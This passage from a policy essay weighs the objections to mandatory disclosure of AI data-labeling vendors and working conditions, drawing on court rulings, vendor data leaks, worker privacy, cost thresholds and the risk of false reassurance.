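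The Ninth Circuit also gave weight to studies in which compulsory reporting cut companies' emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). California had offered no comparable evidence about suppliers' emissions. A state defending a labeling law could cite Guoman She's finding that suppliers improved under California's 2010 act, although none of those suppliers was known to be a labeling vendor.

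The narrative statement could be hard to defend, even though it is the mildest design. The court objected that climate-risk reports make companies give subjective opinions on a contested subject. A law requiring Rowan to give its view of the labor risks in AI would face the same objection, while one requiring a headcount would not. The court also pointed out that California could regulate emissions directly. That point helps those who prefer binding labor duties to disclosure, although California can't easily set wages in Nairobi.

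The decision is preliminary and the judges were split, so it may not last. The same court is considering xAI's appeal, and Popular AI found no decision as of November 28 (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). In a brief in that case, the Knight Institute argues that courts should be lenient towards laws requiring accurate information about commercial products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

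### Vendors as targets

A public list of vendors might help thieves find valuable data, or help a saboteur choose whose raters to bribe. Labeling vendors have had security problems. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed data about the company and its users. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the attackers got in through widely used free software. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*.

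Two exposures of data-labeling documents in 2025 required no break-in. Scale AI left project files for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link, and some were editable. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that journalists reviewed 85 of these documents and that at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google were exposed. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by the vendor Surge AI, that listed websites for workers to use or avoid while helping to train Claude. The spreadsheet was in an open online folder. Futurism reports that Inc. magazine separately uncovered Surge AI's safety guidelines, which cover topics such as medical advice and hate speech.

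Keeping vendors' names off an official list would not have prevented any of this. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies the attack affected, and Scale AI had shared its files in a way that left them open. But these cases don't show how many attackers would use a list if they had one. A saboteur would gain most from knowing which vendor supplies the safety ratings for which model. Rowan's form names its vendors without saying who rates dangerous requests, and a law could keep that detail in the confidential file.

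The file would then be worth stealing, particularly if a regulator kept one for every developer. Auditors could instead inspect the records at the developer's offices and take away only their findings. A public list would have one security benefit, because hospitals using Rowan's chatbot would know to ask what had happened if hackers attacked Larch.

### Workers' privacy

Data workers may reasonably fear that a disclosure rule will expose them along with their employers. The Mercor breach shows how much data about workers a vendor may hold. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions and says the exposed material included biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One suit alleges that the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft, according to The Next Web (2026).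 Another accuses Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

The fixed form needs only totals and ranges, but even these can reveal individual pay when a group is small. If Rowan had only two raters in Norway and published their pay range, each could work out what the other earned. Statistical agencies merge or withhold figures for small groups, and a labeling law could require the same for countries with fewer than ten workers.

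The confidential file is a harder problem, because checking that workers are licensed doctors requires their names. An auditor could look up their licenses at the vendor's office and record only how many were valid. Otherwise the rule would give vendors a reason to collect more identity documents. A form could also include a question about what data developers and their vendors collect about workers, as Partnership on AI's template does, which would make the monitoring public.

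Workers also need a safe way to correct false reports. Open Supply Hub's *Beyond Transparency* (2025), which draws on consultations with 65 unions, worker collectives and civil society groups about digital tools for supply chains, lists political repression and insecure legal status among the barriers to taking part safely. A public comment box under Rowan's form would do little for raters who could lose their jobs for using it.

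### Cost to small developers

A start-up with five employees can't run a compliance department, so legislators usually set a size threshold. California's two climate laws apply to companies with revenue above $1 billion and $500 million respectively. After its recent amendments, the EU directive covers about 1,400 corporate groups, 182 of them American, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *1400 corporate groups covered under CSDDD according to SOMO's updated datahub*.

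Revenue is a poor measure of how many data workers a company relies on. Spending on labeling is a better one, but even a low spending threshold could leave many workers out of the disclosures. At $2 an hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 hours of work, or about 250 full-time raters for a year. If the vendor kept half the money, the rest would still pay for 125. Legislators could avoid this problem by setting the threshold in hours of labeling.

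The cost also depends on the rule's design. A small developer with two vendors could fill in most of Rowan's form from invoices and one email to each vendor, while due diligence three levels down the supply chain would require travel and outside experts. If every developer used the same form, vendors could prepare the wage and headcount figures once for all their clients. Partnership on AI found that decisions affecting data workers are often spread across many teams at large developers, so these companies would have to pay someone to bring the information together, though they can afford to do so.

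### Vendors dropped after exposure

Sama and Appen both lost contracts, and workers fear that publicity could lead to losses like these, though nobody has established that it caused either one. BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, urges clients to "engage and improve conditions, not retreat". Developers don't have to follow that advice, and one facing bad headlines may find it cheaper to leave.

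Compulsory disclosure would weaken one reason for a developer to leave a vendor whose clients are in the news. If only that vendor's clients are getting coverage, the developer can escape attention by switching to an unknown vendor. If every developer must name its vendors and subcontractors, the replacement will appear in the developer's next report. Reporters would still need to visit the new vendor, and they may not have contacts there.

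The form could list the vendors that the developer dropped during the year, the reasons, and the number of workers affected. A due diligence duty could go further and require what Lloyd calls a responsible exit, with notice and help for workers during the transition. The law would have to allow urgent departures, since a client shouldn't have to keep sending data to a vendor that has just been hacked.

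### False reassurance

A hospital might see Rowan's completed form and assume that someone had approved the working conditions. Legislators might make the same mistake and consider the problem solved. Companies' existing efforts show how easily this could happen. When Microsoft assessed the human rights risks in its AI supply chain, it identified low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions. Silva considers this a potentially good step, but finds that outsiders know too little about the vendors to tell whether it has changed anything.

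Small changes to the form would reduce the risk. The form could mark each entry as "checked" or "reported by the company", and show Rowan's lowest wage beside an independent estimate of the local living wage. The hospital would then see if raters earned too little to live on. Random inspections would help more, but the government would have to pay for them.

The fear that disclosure will displace stronger rules is harder to test. Human Rights Watch and other groups spent years documenting platform workers' low pay and sudden suspensions, and governments still went on to adopt the ILO convention, so publicity evidently didn't end the demand for regulation. But that publicity came from workers and campaigners who wanted new rules, and disclosure by companies that want to avoid them may have a different effect.
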